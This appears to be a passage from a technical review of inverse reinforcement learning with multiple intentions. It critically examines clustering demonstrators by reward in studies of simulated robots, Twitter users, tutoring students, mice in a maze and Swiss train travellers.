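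This loss pushes apart even two demonstrations by the same demonstrator, so it groups behaviour only indirectly. The program also cuts short segments out of each demonstration and trains the network to match them with the whole demonstration and with one another. On a simulated arm called Reacher, adding segments raised the NMI from 0.44 to 0.82. Matching segments makes the embedding sensitive to whatever stays constant within a demonstration and differs between demonstrations, which includes a driver's style and the trailer she is towing as well as her aim.

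The next stage links each demonstration to its nearest neighbours in a graph. If the graph falls into separate pieces, those pieces are the clusters. Otherwise, the program looks for communities, which are sets of demonstrations with more links among themselves than expected by chance. It tries many settings and keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly. The user doesn't have to supply K, but the program treats any cluster with less than 2% of the demonstrations as noise, so it would miss a small enough minority.

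Finally, CoMI-IRL applies ordinary IRL to each cluster separately. Mone and Oliehoek tried both GAIL and adversarial IRL (AIRL). AIRL builds a reward f into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)]

D is the probability that the pair came from a demonstrator. When the policy matches the demonstrations, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But f then equals log π(a|s), so it still ranks the actions.

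### Five robots and the wrong number of codes

Mone and Oliehoek tested the method on five simulated robots. Reacher and Pusher are arms with six possible goals each. Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah can move forwards, move backwards or balance. They trained one policy for each goal by reinforcement learning and recorded 100 demonstrations from each policy. They compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, the latent-code method that needs a preset K and a few labels, and with two simple clustering algorithms applied to the raw demonstrations. The table gives the average NMI over five runs.

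| Method | Reacher (K* = 6) | Pusher (K* = 6) | Walker (K* = 3) | Hopper (K* = 3) | HalfCheetah (K* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, K = 6 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| K-means, K = 12 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Graph clustering, K inferred | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
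| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| CoMI-IRL, K inferred | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A wrong K hurt Ess-InfoGAIL. On Pusher, its score fell from 0.90 with six codes to 0.62 with twelve. Splitting each true group in half would give 0.84, and k-means with K = 12 scored 0.87, so Ess-InfoGAIL must have mixed demonstrations with different goals. Its spare codes, like InfoGAIL's, cannot simply be copies of the others.

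The design of the test may have added to the damage, because Mone and Oliehoek created the extra codes by duplicating the labelled examples. Different codes therefore had identical examples, which no classifier could tell apart. A large K is not harmful in itself. When Fu and colleagues gave the method one code for each Reacher target, their measure of how well the codes control the policy fell only from 0.71 with two targets to 0.61 with twelve.

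The simple algorithms also did well on some robots. Graph clustering of the raw demonstrations was perfect on Pusher and Hopper without being given K, so grouping behaviour first was enough on those robots, regardless of the embedding. The embedding mattered most on Reacher and Walker, where different behaviours overlap in the raw data. All the true groups were the same size, so Ess-InfoGAIL's ability to handle unequal groups gave it no advantage. Mone and Oliehoek expect their own graph method to become less reliable when groups are unequal.

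They also tried a nonparametric Bayesian method that infers K. They estimated that a single round would take 50 hours with planning inside the sampler, so they replaced planning with simple controllers. This version scored 0 on four robots and 0.07 on Walker. The result confirms that planning takes a lot of computation, but it is weak evidence against grouping by reward because the version they ran did no planning.

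### Twelve clusters for six targets

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters instead of six. The scores suggest that it split the groups without mixing them. CoMI-IRL had an NMI of 0.84 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.63, close to the 0.84 and 0.62 that would result from dividing six groups of 100 exactly in half.

Mone and Oliehoek found that the two clusters for each target differed in the bend of the elbow. In one, the average elbow angle was negative, between −0.77 and −2.08 radians depending on the target. In the other it was positive, between 0.80 and 2.16. This follows from the geometry of an arm with two links. If the links have lengths l₁ and l₂ and the target is at distance d from the shoulder, the elbow angle θ must satisfy

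cos θ = (d² − l₁² − l₂²) / (2l₁l₂)

Since θ and −θ have the same cosine, the arm can reach the target either way.

Mone and Oliehoek count this as a success because the method found a real difference that nobody had specified in advance. The difference is also useful for controlling a robot, since CoMI-IRL's policies let an operator choose the elbow position for each target. Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes produced one policy per target, and for one target the elbow angle varied widely between runs.

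The twelve clusters represent only six intentions as this literature defines them, because a single policy, trained on a single reward, produced both clusters for each target. The two clusters may not even reflect different styles of movement. In the Reacher set-up that Fu and colleagues designed, the elbow starts at a random angle between −π/2 and π/2. Mone and Oliehoek followed that work in training their policies, and if they kept those starting angles, the elbow may have stayed bent in whichever direction it started. The even split fits this explanation. A policy that favoured one elbow position would move the arm into it whatever the starting angle, so comparing the bend at the start and end of each movement could show whether the policy favoured a position or kept the initial one.

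The number of clusters, twelve, also depends on the graph. The program checks graphs that link each demonstration to 15, 30, 50 or 75 neighbours. With 75 neighbours, a demonstration in a cluster of 50 must have at least 26 links outside the cluster, so the twelve clusters could be disconnected from each other only in a sparser graph.

Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, grouped behaviour before inferring rewards. In their experiment, 18 people worked with a robot to place and drill three screws. The participants first took the robot's role to show how they wanted it to drill. The researchers described each cluster by how often one action followed another, chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, and then inferred a reward for each cluster.

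Clustering separated people into two types. One type waited until all the screws were in place before having them drilled, and the other had each screw drilled immediately. The clusters matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. The expert called the types "safe" and "efficient", which sound like values, but everyone was doing the same job. Someone might wait because she fears the drill, or because she finds it tidier to place all the screws first. The match with the expert's labels shows that the two patterns were distinct, but not that the names describe why people followed them. The reason may not matter for a robot that only has to drill at the right moment.

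### Rewards that include the elbow

Mone and Oliehoek judged the inferred rewards using the EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) distance. It removes differences due to shaping, constants and scale, then measures the correlation r between two rewards over a broad sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − r)/2), so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

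On the other four robots, CoMI-IRL's rewards came closer to the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL's did. On Pusher, the average distance was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the best version of Ess-InfoGAIL. These correspond to correlations of roughly 0.77 and 0.18. Reacher was different:

| Method on Reacher | Separate rewards | Combined rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CoMI-IRL with AIRL | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CoMI-IRL with GAIL | 0.78 | 0.62 |
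| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.62 | – |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Taken separately, CoMI-IRL's rewards had almost no correlation with the true reward, which depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target. An elbow-up cluster contains no elbow-down movements, so the reward learned from it gives those movements low scores even when they reach the target.

Combining the rewards means taking, for each move, the higher score from the clusters that share a target. Suppose the fingertip is either on or off the target and the elbow either up or down, with all four cases equally common. The true reward is 1 on target and 0 off it. If the elbow-up cluster's reward is 1 only when the fingertip is on target with the elbow up, its correlation with the true reward is 0.58, which corresponds to a distance of 0.46. The equivalent elbow-down reward is just as far from the true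 reward, but the higher of the two matches it exactly. In the experiment, combining reduced the distance from 0.71 to 0.54, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4. Combining did not help Ess-InfoGAIL with twelve codes, probably because the codes did not divide each target's movements into complementary halves.

This repair requires knowing which clusters share a target. Combining clusters with different targets would reward the arm for reaching any of those targets. The researchers knew the targets, but CoMI-IRL has no step that identifies which clusters share one.

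The policies built from the separate rewards nevertheless did better at reaching the targets than those of any other method compared. Always reaching with the elbow up does not lower a policy's true reward, which ignores the elbow. But if an obstacle blocked the elbow-up route, the true reward would favour bending the arm the other way, and the cluster's reward might not. Successful imitation is therefore weak evidence that a cluster's reward describes what its members want.

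### A shared task and personal strategies

Mone and Oliehoek connect the gain from combining rewards to a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020. The model, R₀ + α_iR_i, adds a personal strategy reward to a shared task reward. Chen and colleagues' method, multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD), fits both parts with AIRL. Demonstrations of every strategy help to fit R₀, while only those of strategy i help to fit R_i. A penalty on the size of R_i pushes whatever the strategies have in common into R₀. MSRD requires each demonstration to be labelled with its strategy.

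Chen and colleagues tested it on a pendulum balanced in 20 different ways and on a one-legged robot that hopped or crawled. The shared part had correlations of 0.998 and 0.943 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 and 0.89 for AIRL without the split. On the pendulum, the strategy parts had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true strategy rewards, compared with 0.64 for rewards fitted to each strategy alone. However, the researchers had trained the simulated demonstrators on a task reward plus a weighted strategy reward, which is the same form that the model assumes.

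Ten students also guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. The shared reward averaged 1.48 for successful returns and 1.28 for the same recordings altered to make the ball miss, so it reflected something about the task. Each student performed all three strokes on instruction, so the strategies were known in advance and not specific to individual students.

Behaviour alone does not determine how rewards split into shared and personal parts, because anything added to the shared part can be subtracted from the personal parts. The penalty favours small personal parts, but with only two groups it may still not determine the split. For example, if driving fast is worth 4 to hurried drivers and −2 to careful ones, any shared value from −2 to 4 leaves personal parts whose sizes add up to 6, so the shared reward could favour speed or oppose it.

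MSRD also assumes that everyone puts the common task first, which is reasonable for table tennis. If two groups disagree about what matters most, though, the "task" is only what they agree on, and the model treats their disagreement as a difference in strategy.

*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for labels with a method called FLAIR. FLAIR takes demonstrations one at a time and tries to reproduce each one by blending the actions of its existing policies. If the best blend visits states similar enough to those in the demonstration, FLAIR stores the blending weights. Otherwise, it trains a new policy with AIRL and keeps that policy as a new strategy if it fits the demonstration better than the blend does.

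FLAIR uses the weights to train the strategy rewards. If a demonstration is 30% slice, the slice reward should make it 0.3 times as probable as a pure slice, so its return should be lower by log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. A person can therefore be a mixture of types instead of belonging to a single cluster. Blending two good actions may produce a bad one, but FLAIR checks the resulting behaviour before accepting it.

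In three simulated tasks, FLAIR's shared reward had correlations of 0.95, 0.61 and 0.58 with the true one, so it was much less accurate on the harder tasks. MSRD's policies earned less reward than plain AIRL's in two of the three. The number of strategies FLAIR finds does not show how many kinds of demonstrator there are. Given 100 demonstrations built from five basic policies, it produced 17, 10 and 6 strategies in the three tasks.

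In the most relevant experiment, 28 people each demonstrated their preferred table tennis stroke, and FLAIR modelled each stroke as a blend of four that another person had taught the robot. The participants then watched the robot play and rated it without being told the order of the policies. They gave FLAIR's blends an average of 96.6 for matching their preferences, compared with 90.0 for policies trained from scratch on their own demonstrations. Few experiments in this literature have demonstrators rate how well the method captured their preferences. However, these ratings concern how to hit a ball and don't cover what the players wanted from the game.

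### The case for grouping by reward

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues grouped demonstrations by the objective that explains them, and the Reacher arm is a good example of why this is useful. A single reward for bringing the fingertip close to the target explains an elbow-up movement from one starting position and an elbow-down movement from another, so grouping by reward gives no reason to separate them. Similarly, a careful driver may drive slowly in heavy traffic and quickly on an empty road.

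Grouping by reward also gives more weight to the choices that distinguish one aim from another. Suppose a drive has 30 steps, and hurried and careful drivers would act alike on all but the two where they meet a gap. The other 28 steps cancel out of the likelihood ratio, and taking both gaps fast favours the hurried reward by about 11 to 1. An embedding has no such rule for weighting steps, so it may group the drives by the lane where they spent most of their time.

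These advantages depend on having the right features, transition function and choice sharpness, none of which CoMI-IRL needs to form its groups. A compromise is to group by behaviour first and then use rewards to revise the groups, as Snoswell and colleagues do when they cluster feature totals before running EM. An analyst could likewise fit one reward to each pair of CoMI-IRL's clusters and merge the pair if that reward explains both nearly as well as two separate rewards do. This test should merge the two elbow clusters for the same target and keep clusters with different targets apart. It works only if the data record the circumstances that separated the clusters. The arm's state includes its joint angles, but a GPS trace does not show whether a car is towing a trailer.

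## Clustering real people from records of what they did

Most of the demonstrators so far were programs or people acting out roles, so the researchers knew what each one was trying to do. With ordinary people, an analyst can usually check the clusters only against other facts about the same people, such as their test scores. To find kinds of people, the method must also assign each person, rather than each recording, to a cluster.

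### Inferring a reward without a simulator

*Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) proposed Σ-GIRL, a method of this kind that needs neither a transition function nor a simulator. It is based on the idea that someone who behaves as well as possible cannot gain from a small change in behaviour.

Σ-GIRL first fits a policy with parameters u to each person's recorded choices. Let F(u) be the list of discounted feature totals that this policy can expect, so that its expected return is θ·F(u). If the matrix G contains the slopes of F with respect to u, the slope of the return is Gθ. For the reward that the person is pursuing, this slope must be zero:

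Gθ = 0

Suppose a driver's policy has one parameter, her tendency to go fast, and the features are speed and safety. If a slight increase in this tendency would add 2 to her speed total and subtract 6 from her safety total, the slope of her return is 2θ_speed − 6θ_safety. This is zero only if speed has three times the weight of safety, so the inferred weights are 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for safety. A driver who cared more about safety would have chosen a lower speed.

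The recorded demonstrations are enough to estimate G. If choices that lean towards going fast tend to come before collisions, for example, the estimate will show that going fast costs safety. But the estimate Ĝ is noisy, so there is usually no θ that makes the slope exactly zero. Σ-GIRL therefore looks for the θ that minimises

D(θ) = n(Ĝθ)ᵀC(θ)⁻¹(Ĝθ)

where n is the number of demonstrations and C(θ)/n is the covariance of Ĝθ. With a single policy parameter, D is the squared number of standard errors between the estimated slope and zero. The likelihood of a person's data under θ is proportional to exp(−D/2), and EM uses this in place of the product of choice probabilities.

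In the example, equal weights on speed and safety would leave a slope of −2. If the standard error is 1, D is 4, and the likelihood is 0.14 times as high as with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If two equally large clusters have these two sets of weights, the driver belongs to the one that puts more weight on speed with probability 0.88. Four times as many drives would halve the standard error and raise the probability to 0.9997. All of a person's demonstrations contribute to the same slope estimate, so the method assigns people to clusters, not individual recordings. The analyst still has to choose the number of clusters, K.

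Σ-GIRL does not need a value for the choice sharpness β, but it makes another strong assumption, that the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. This fixes the scale of the reward, but it also requires the analyst to decide in advance which direction of each feature is good. If someone dislikes a feature that the analyst counted as desirable, the lowest weight they can receive on it is zero. The restriction exists because the slope is zero for a person who behaves as badly as possible, as well as for one who behaves as well as possible.

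Ramponi and colleagues tested the grouping on a map with puddles. One simulated walker ignored the puddles, and three others avoided them by different but equally good routes. Σ-GIRL grouped the three together more reliably than MLIRL did, and it took 1 to 2 seconds, compared with 60 to 95 for MLIRL. Grouping also improved the inferred reward. Σ-GIRL could not recover the right weights using only data from the walker who always set off upwards. It could when it combined those data with data from a walker who had the same aim but always set off downwards, partly because the two routes differed.

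### Fourteen Twitter accounts

Ramponi and colleagues then applied Σ-GIRL to 14 Twitter accounts to study why their owners retweeted some posts and not others. They collected 468,304 posts from the 5,745 accounts that the 14 followed, covering November 2018 to January 2019. Nobody had recorded which posts each user saw, so they assumed that a user saw each post with probability 0.01.

The reward had three features. One was the popularity of the post, measured by likes and retweets, which counted only if the user retweeted it. The others were the number of retweets among the last ten posts seen and a measure of the time since the last retweet. The researchers set K = 3 and obtained these weights:

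| Cluster | Accounts | Popularity | Recent retweets | Time since last retweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The researchers describe the first cluster as standard users, who follow many accounts, have fewer followers and often retweet popular posts. Users in the second cluster prefer not to retweet too often and had used the network little. Those in the third retweet almost anything popular, and the researchers found a bot, a company and two human-resources managers among them.

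The third cluster is the best evidence that the method found something real, because the features did not include account type. If its four accounts were the only commercial ones among the 14, a random choice of four would pick them all about once in 1,000 tries. However, Ramponi and colleagues report checking account types only in this cluster, so the other two clusters may also contain commercial accounts. And a manager who retweets popular posts for work may not personally like them, in which case the cluster would reflect the manager's job more than their taste.

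The assumption about what users saw may also have affected the weights. If Twitter showed popular posts more often, a user who retweeted at random from her screen would seem to prefer popular posts. Her inferred reward would then reflect the platform's selection rather than her own preferences. Separating the two would require a log of the posts shown to each user.

### Students who choose how they are taught

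Tutoring software keeps more complete records, since it logs what the student saw as well as what she did. *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied EM with MLIRL to data from 127 college students learning probability. At each step of a problem, a student could work out the answer herself or have the program show it. Each student spent about two hours on some 400 steps.

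The program described the student's situation by 142 features, including the time per step, the share of correct answers and the number of hints. MLIRL requires discrete states, so Yang and colleagues divided the features into five categories and clustered each into three or four levels. This produced 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 states. They raised the number of student groups, K, from 2 until a group was empty or the fit hardly changed, and stopped at three.

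They then compared the groups on tests taken before and after the training. They measured learning by the normalized gain, 100 × (post − pre)/(100 − pre), which is the percentage of the possible improvement that a student achieved. The post-test contained 14 problems like those in the pre-test and six harder ones, so there are two versions of the gain. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets for the gains.

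| Name given to the group | Students | Pre-test | Gain, similar problems | Gain, all problems | Hours | Steps worked out alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-oriented | 50 | 73.9 | 55.9 (45.3) | 23.4 (53.6) | 2.52 | 88% |
| Efficient-oriented | 64 | 76.2 | 43.9 (92.4) | −4.4 (127.2) | 2.18 | 85% |
| No learning | 13 | 81.9 | −21.1 (212.1) | −98.4 (340.4) | 2.10 | 77% |

The differences in gain and time were statistically significant. Test scores taken outside the training are a better check than most studies in this literature have. Groups formed in simpler ways failed this check. When Yang and colleagues sorted the students by how closely they followed a single policy fitted to all of them, the groups differed in time but not in learning.

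The result for the smallest group is fragile, though, because the normalized gain magnifies losses by students who start near the top. A 24-point fall from 50 gives a gain of −48, while the same fall from 98 gives −1,200. If one of the 13 students had fallen from 98 to 74 and the other 12 had gained nothing, the group's average would be −92 and its standard deviation 333, close to the published −98 and 340. A single student may therefore account for most of the difference that gave the group its name. The group also had the highest pre-test average, so some of its members may have asked for answers because they already knew the material.

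The names also go beyond what the data support. "Learning-oriented" describes an aim, but Yang and colleagues chose the names after comparing scores and times, and nobody asked the students what they wanted. A student who badly wanted to learn but failed would belong with "no learning". A student might also take two and a half hours because they were thorough or because they were slow.

### Groups that carry over to later students

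Chi, who worked on the 2020 study, later supervised the thesis *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, which continues this work on the same kind of tutor. Its first study, originally published in 2024, avoids dividing the features into levels by fitting a policy to each cluster with a neural network. The network f gives every action a number f(s, a), and these numbers define both the policy and a probability for each situation:

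π(a|s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp f(s, a′)

p(s) ∝ Σ_a exp f(s, a)

Training makes the recorded choices probable under the first formula and the recorded situations probable under the second. The idea is that a good policy should lead to the situations the demonstrators reached. But training does not use the transition function, so it cannot guarantee that the policy would reach those situations.

This time, the students chose whether to solve each of up to twelve problems alone, solve it together with the program or study a worked solution. The study used only the 53 of 128 students who had moved up to a higher performance band between the two tests or had stayed in the top one. EM sorted them into groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4.

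The four groups did not differ significantly in test scores, learning gain or training time, which is unsurprising because everyone in the sample had done well. The study therefore has no outside evidence, like the learning gains of 2020, that the groups differ in anything but their choices. The argument for the groups is that they improve prediction. With several policies, the method predicted 79.5% of held-out students' choices, compared with 73.7% for one policy fitted to everybody.

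In a second, more demanding test, the method found five clusters among 24 students from spring 2021 and used them to predict the choices of 29 students from spring 2022. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the single policy. How fair this comparison is depends on how the method assigns new students to clusters. If it uses the same choices it then predicts, having several policies to pick from gives it an advantage even when the clusters are meaningless. Assigning each student to a cluster from the first few problems and predicting choices on the rest would remove this advantage.

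The shares of the five clusters did not differ significantly between the two semesters (p = 0.55), but with so few students, this is weak evidence that the groups are stable. One cluster fell from 9 of 24 students (38%) to 5 of 29 (17%), and the overall difference was still not significant. The two semesters also had different students, so the comparison can show whether the mix of groups in a class changed, but not whether an individual student would stay in the same group.

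The thesis also applies the method to hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock. In the largest of three datasets, several policies predicted treatment much better than a single policy did, but the results for the other two were mixed. The unit being clustered is again a problem, because each record follows a patient, whom several clinicians may treat. A cluster could therefore reflect how ill the patients were rather than what any clinician was aiming for.

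### Latent types in economics

Economists fitted groups to people's decisions long before the first work on multiple intentions. In *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, Keane and Wolpin (1997) used eleven years of survey data to model how young American men chose between school, work and different occupations. In lecture slides on this work, Heckman (2021) gives the sample as 1,400 white men aged 16 to 26 and notes that the model includes unobserved "types" of men.

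The approach has much in common with EM-based IRL. A man's choice this year affects his later options because schooling and work experience raise his wages. The economists therefore have to solve a planning problem for each candidate set of preferences they try while fitting the model. When the model includes types, the likelihood of one man's record has the same form as the mixture for drivers. This likelihood covers all the years of his record, so each man keeps the same type throughout.

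The economic data have two advantages over most IRL data. First, they include wages, which provide information about what a man can earn, separately from what he chooses. Someone who leaves school early may dislike studying or may be able to earn well without it, and wages help to distinguish these cases. A driving log has no comparable measure of skill. Second, the records span years, so a model can be tested on what the same people do much later, which is harder than predicting held-out choices from the same session. Keane and Wolpin found that their model fitted the data on schooling, work, occupations and wages very well, and that it gave reasonable forecasts of later work decisions.

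### How many choices reveal a type

Adding more people to a dataset cannot make up for having too few choices from each. In the earlier equal mixture of drivers, hurried drivers take a gap fast 88% of the time and careful drivers 27%. If each record covers only one gap, a researcher can estimate only the overall rate of 57%, which countless mixtures would produce.

Two gaps per driver are still not enough. In another population, 70% of drivers might go fast 78% of the time and the other 30% only 11% of the time. Apart from rounding, both populations have the same shares of drivers with no, one and two fast choices, so even data on a million drivers would not be enough to tell which population they came from. A third gap per driver would make this possible, because 22% of drivers in the first population and 29% in the second would go fast exactly two times out of three.

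Two types involve three unknowns, namely each type's probability of going fast and the share of people in one type. If each person's record contains T choices made in the same situation, the records provide only T independent frequencies. In general, K types have K probabilities and K − 1 free shares, so separating them takes at least 2K − 1 choices per person. Records that cover several situations provide more frequencies and can separate more types. A reward function reduces the number of unknowns by linking a person's choices across situations, but this helps only if the model of choice is right.

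Repetition alone does not prove that types exist, because habit also makes people repeat themselves. Drivers could all be alike, with each more likely to go fast if she went fast at the last gap. The two explanations can be distinguished by comparing choices that are far apart. With hurried and careful types, the correlation between a driver's choices at any two gaps is 0.38, however many gaps lie between them. If habit produces a correlation of 0.38 between neighbouring gaps, the correlation falls to 0.14 for gaps two apart and 0.05 for gaps three apart. Fitting a mixture model that leaves out habit will tend to produce extra types.

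### Aims that change partway through

A driver may hurry until she has made up lost time and then relax. A method that assumes one aim for the whole record has to describe her with a compromise between the two aims or put her in a cluster that fits only part of her trip. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015), an early alternative, lets several reward functions produce a single demonstration and uses EM to learn both the rewards and the probabilities of switching between them in each state.

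*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), or PRISM, makes the switches depend on what has happened so far. A person may give up after the fifth failure and not the first, which a rule that considers only the current state cannot express. PRISM uses a recurrent neural network, a type that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network gives every intention a weight, and EM proceeds as follows:

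1. Compute the responsibilities for each step from the network's weights and the current rewards.
2. Train the network to predict the responsibilities. An optional penalty discourages rapid switching.
3. Refit each reward to all the steps, weighted by their responsibilities.

The third step is fast because PRISM solves for the reward directly by least squares instead of searching for it by gradient steps. This is possible because, under the noisy-choice model, the difference in Q between two actions follows from how often people choose each. But PRISM needs the transition function and a list of discrete states.

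The first test used a simulated traveller on a 5 × 5 grid who heads for one corner but may give up and return to the opposite one. Each barrier she meets raises the probability of switching by 0.15, up to 0.9. PRISM's estimates of when she switched followed this hidden build-up of frustration. Its inferred rewards were less impressive. For the "abandon" intention, PRISM had an average error of 5.60, compared with 6.74 for a single-reward method. For the "goal" intention, the single-reward method did better, with 2.06 to PRISM's 2.40, although the paper's text says that PRISM had the lowest error for both.

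The next test used ten thirsty mice, which explored a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. They could collect water at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers cut the records into 238 segments of 500 steps and set K = 3. One of the resulting rewards led to the water, another led back to the entrance, and the third had no clear destination, which they interpreted as exploring. Earlier methods had found the same three modes in these data. This agreement is encouraging, and so is the tendency of switches between modes to coincide with visits to the water or the entrance.

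PRISM also predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier switching method, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per step compared with −0.73. This comparison may overstate PRISM's advantage, because its network receives the action taken at a step before it sets the weights for that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and one intention goes left with probability 0.9 while the other goes right with probability 0.9. A network that receives the turn as input can put all its weight on the matching intention and score 0.9 every time. Without that input, no method could average better than 0.5. If the published likelihoods use these weights, part of PRISM's advantage comes from using the action it is supposed to predict as an input.

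The same effect would explain why likelihood could not determine the number of intentions. For the mice, the fit kept improving up to K = 6, the largest number tried, though the gains kept shrinking after K = 3. The researchers chose three because the maze had two obvious destinations and because earlier work had used three.

In the last test, people steered a robot arm, and PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Someone putting a cup on a shelf has to approach it, grasp it and carry it, and a single reward for getting the cup there could explain all three stages. How many intentions a record contains therefore depends partly on the timescale, since an operator who wants to close the gripper in the next second can also want to tidy the kitchen over the next minute.

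The tutoring research ran into a similar difficulty. A 2025 study in the thesis divided each session into stretches with similar situations, then grouped the stretches by policy, using 89 students with high gains out of 221 from four semesters. This method predicted 76.3% of later students' choices, compared with 70.5% for a version that assumed each student kept one policy throughout. The thesis contrasts a student whose whole session fell into one kind of situation with another who moved through several, and suggests that the second student's intentions were shifting. But the kinds of situation are defined by features such as the difficulty of the problem and the student's results so far, so a student with one steady aim would also move between them when the problems became harder.

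### A trait or a passing state

Suppose half of all drivers are hurried and half are careful on any given day, and a researcher records each driver for one day. There might be two kinds of drivers, one always hurried and the other always careful, or every driver might be hurried every other day. Both populations would produce the same data, so a clustering method would report two groups of equal size in either case. Longer recordings on the same day would make the assignments more certain but would not help determine which explanation is correct.

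A second day of records would help show whether hurry is a trait or a passing state. Every driver should fall into the same cluster on both days if hurry is a trait, but only half should if it is a state unrelated from one day to the next. Clustering mistakes bring these two predictions closer together. If the method assigns 10% of drivers to the wrong cluster each day, agreement for a true trait falls to 82%. A result of 70% would then suggest a mixture of the two, with some drivers hurried most days and others only now and then.

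Neither the Twitter study nor the tutoring studies made this comparison. The Twitter records covered three months, so Ramponi and colleagues could have clustered the accounts separately for each month and checked whether the same accounts were grouped together each time. The 2020 tutoring data came from about two hours of training per student, which is too short to distinguish a student's usual approach from her mood that day. Keane and Wolpin's data cover eleven years, which is long enough, but their model assumes that each person's type is fixed and does not test this.

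Individuals may also differ lastingly in how they switch between aims that they all share. None of the mice seeks water all the time, but one might give up exploring after ten minutes and another after an hour. An analyst could look for such differences by estimating each individual's switching probabilities and clustering those estimates.

Whether the groups need to reflect lasting preferences or only current ones depends on how someone will use them. For a tutoring program choosing the next exercise, what matters is what the student wants now, and it makes little difference whether she will want the same next week. Someone who reports that half of a population prefers speed to safety is claiming a lasting difference between people. That claim is false if all the drivers are in a hurry every other day, and a car set up permanently for either group would suit its owner only half the time.

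## Train travellers in Switzerland and the values of a society

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) try to describe what a whole society values. They assume that people agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. They therefore describe a society by one shared measure of each value and a few groups of people, each with its own weights for the values.

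"Clustering demonstrators by intention in multiple-reward inverse reinforcement learning" tests its method on 388 train travellers in Switzerland. The travellers said in a survey which of two routes they would take, so the data are stated choices rather than demonstrations of what they did. Each answer is a single choice, so the method needs neither a transition function nor planning, which removes two sources of error. But a traveller who says she would pay 20 francs to save half an hour does not have to pay, so her answer may not match what she would do.

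### One measure of each value, several sets of weights

For each value v, a function A_v(e) scores how well a route e serves it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the set of these functions a grounding, because it ties the name of a value to something measurable. A value system is a list of positive weights that add up to 1. It ranks routes by their weighted total:

S(e) = w₁A₁(e) + … + w_mA_m(e)

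Suppose a fast train scores −1 on time and −3 on cost, and a cheap one scores −3 on time and −1 on cost. A group with weights of 0.7 on time and 0.3 on cost gives the fast train −1.6 and the cheap one −2.4, so it prefers the fast train. A group with the weights swapped prefers the cheap one. Travellers choose according to the noisy-choice model with β = 1.

Putting everyone in one group gives the shortest description of a society, and giving each person a separate group gives the most faithful one. Two measures express this trade-off. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that her group's weights predict, averaged over people. Conciseness is the share of choices on which two groups' weights would disagree, calculated for the two groups that disagree least. The method looks for the groups that maximise

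conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The ratio is 2.77, with a conciseness of 0.43 and a representativeness of 0.845. It adapts the Dunn index, a standard measure that compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. The grounding must also be coherent, meaning it agrees as often as possible with people's judgements about single values, such as which of two routes is more comfortable.

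The ratio can favour weights that exaggerate the differences between groups over weights that describe the groups more accurately. Suppose two groups differ mildly. Weights that describe them well disagree on 20% of choices and predict 90% correctly, so the ratio is 2. More extreme weights that disagree on 50% of choices and predict 80% correctly have a ratio of 2.5.

### Finding the groups

The algorithm adapts its clustering step from MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for training language models on the preferences of different groups. The step works like EM, except that it assigns each person entirely to the group whose weights best match her choices. Because it groups people rather than single choices, all nine of a traveller's answers go to the same group.

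In the refitting step, neural networks compute the value scores, and gradient steps adjust the scores and the weights together. The aims are to predict the choices of each group's members, push the two most similar groups apart and keep the scores coherent. Coherence takes priority because the penalty for incoherence grows whenever coherence falls below the best level reached so far.

EM can stop at a poor grouping, so the program runs it inside an evolutionary search. With three groups, the program keeps five candidate solutions in memory. It repeatedly picks one, favouring those with good scores, and sometimes mutates it. A mutation either dissolves a group and reassigns its members at random or creates a new group and moves some people into it. It also adds noise to the scores and weights. A few rounds of EM then refine the candidate. The refined candidate may replace a worse one in memory.

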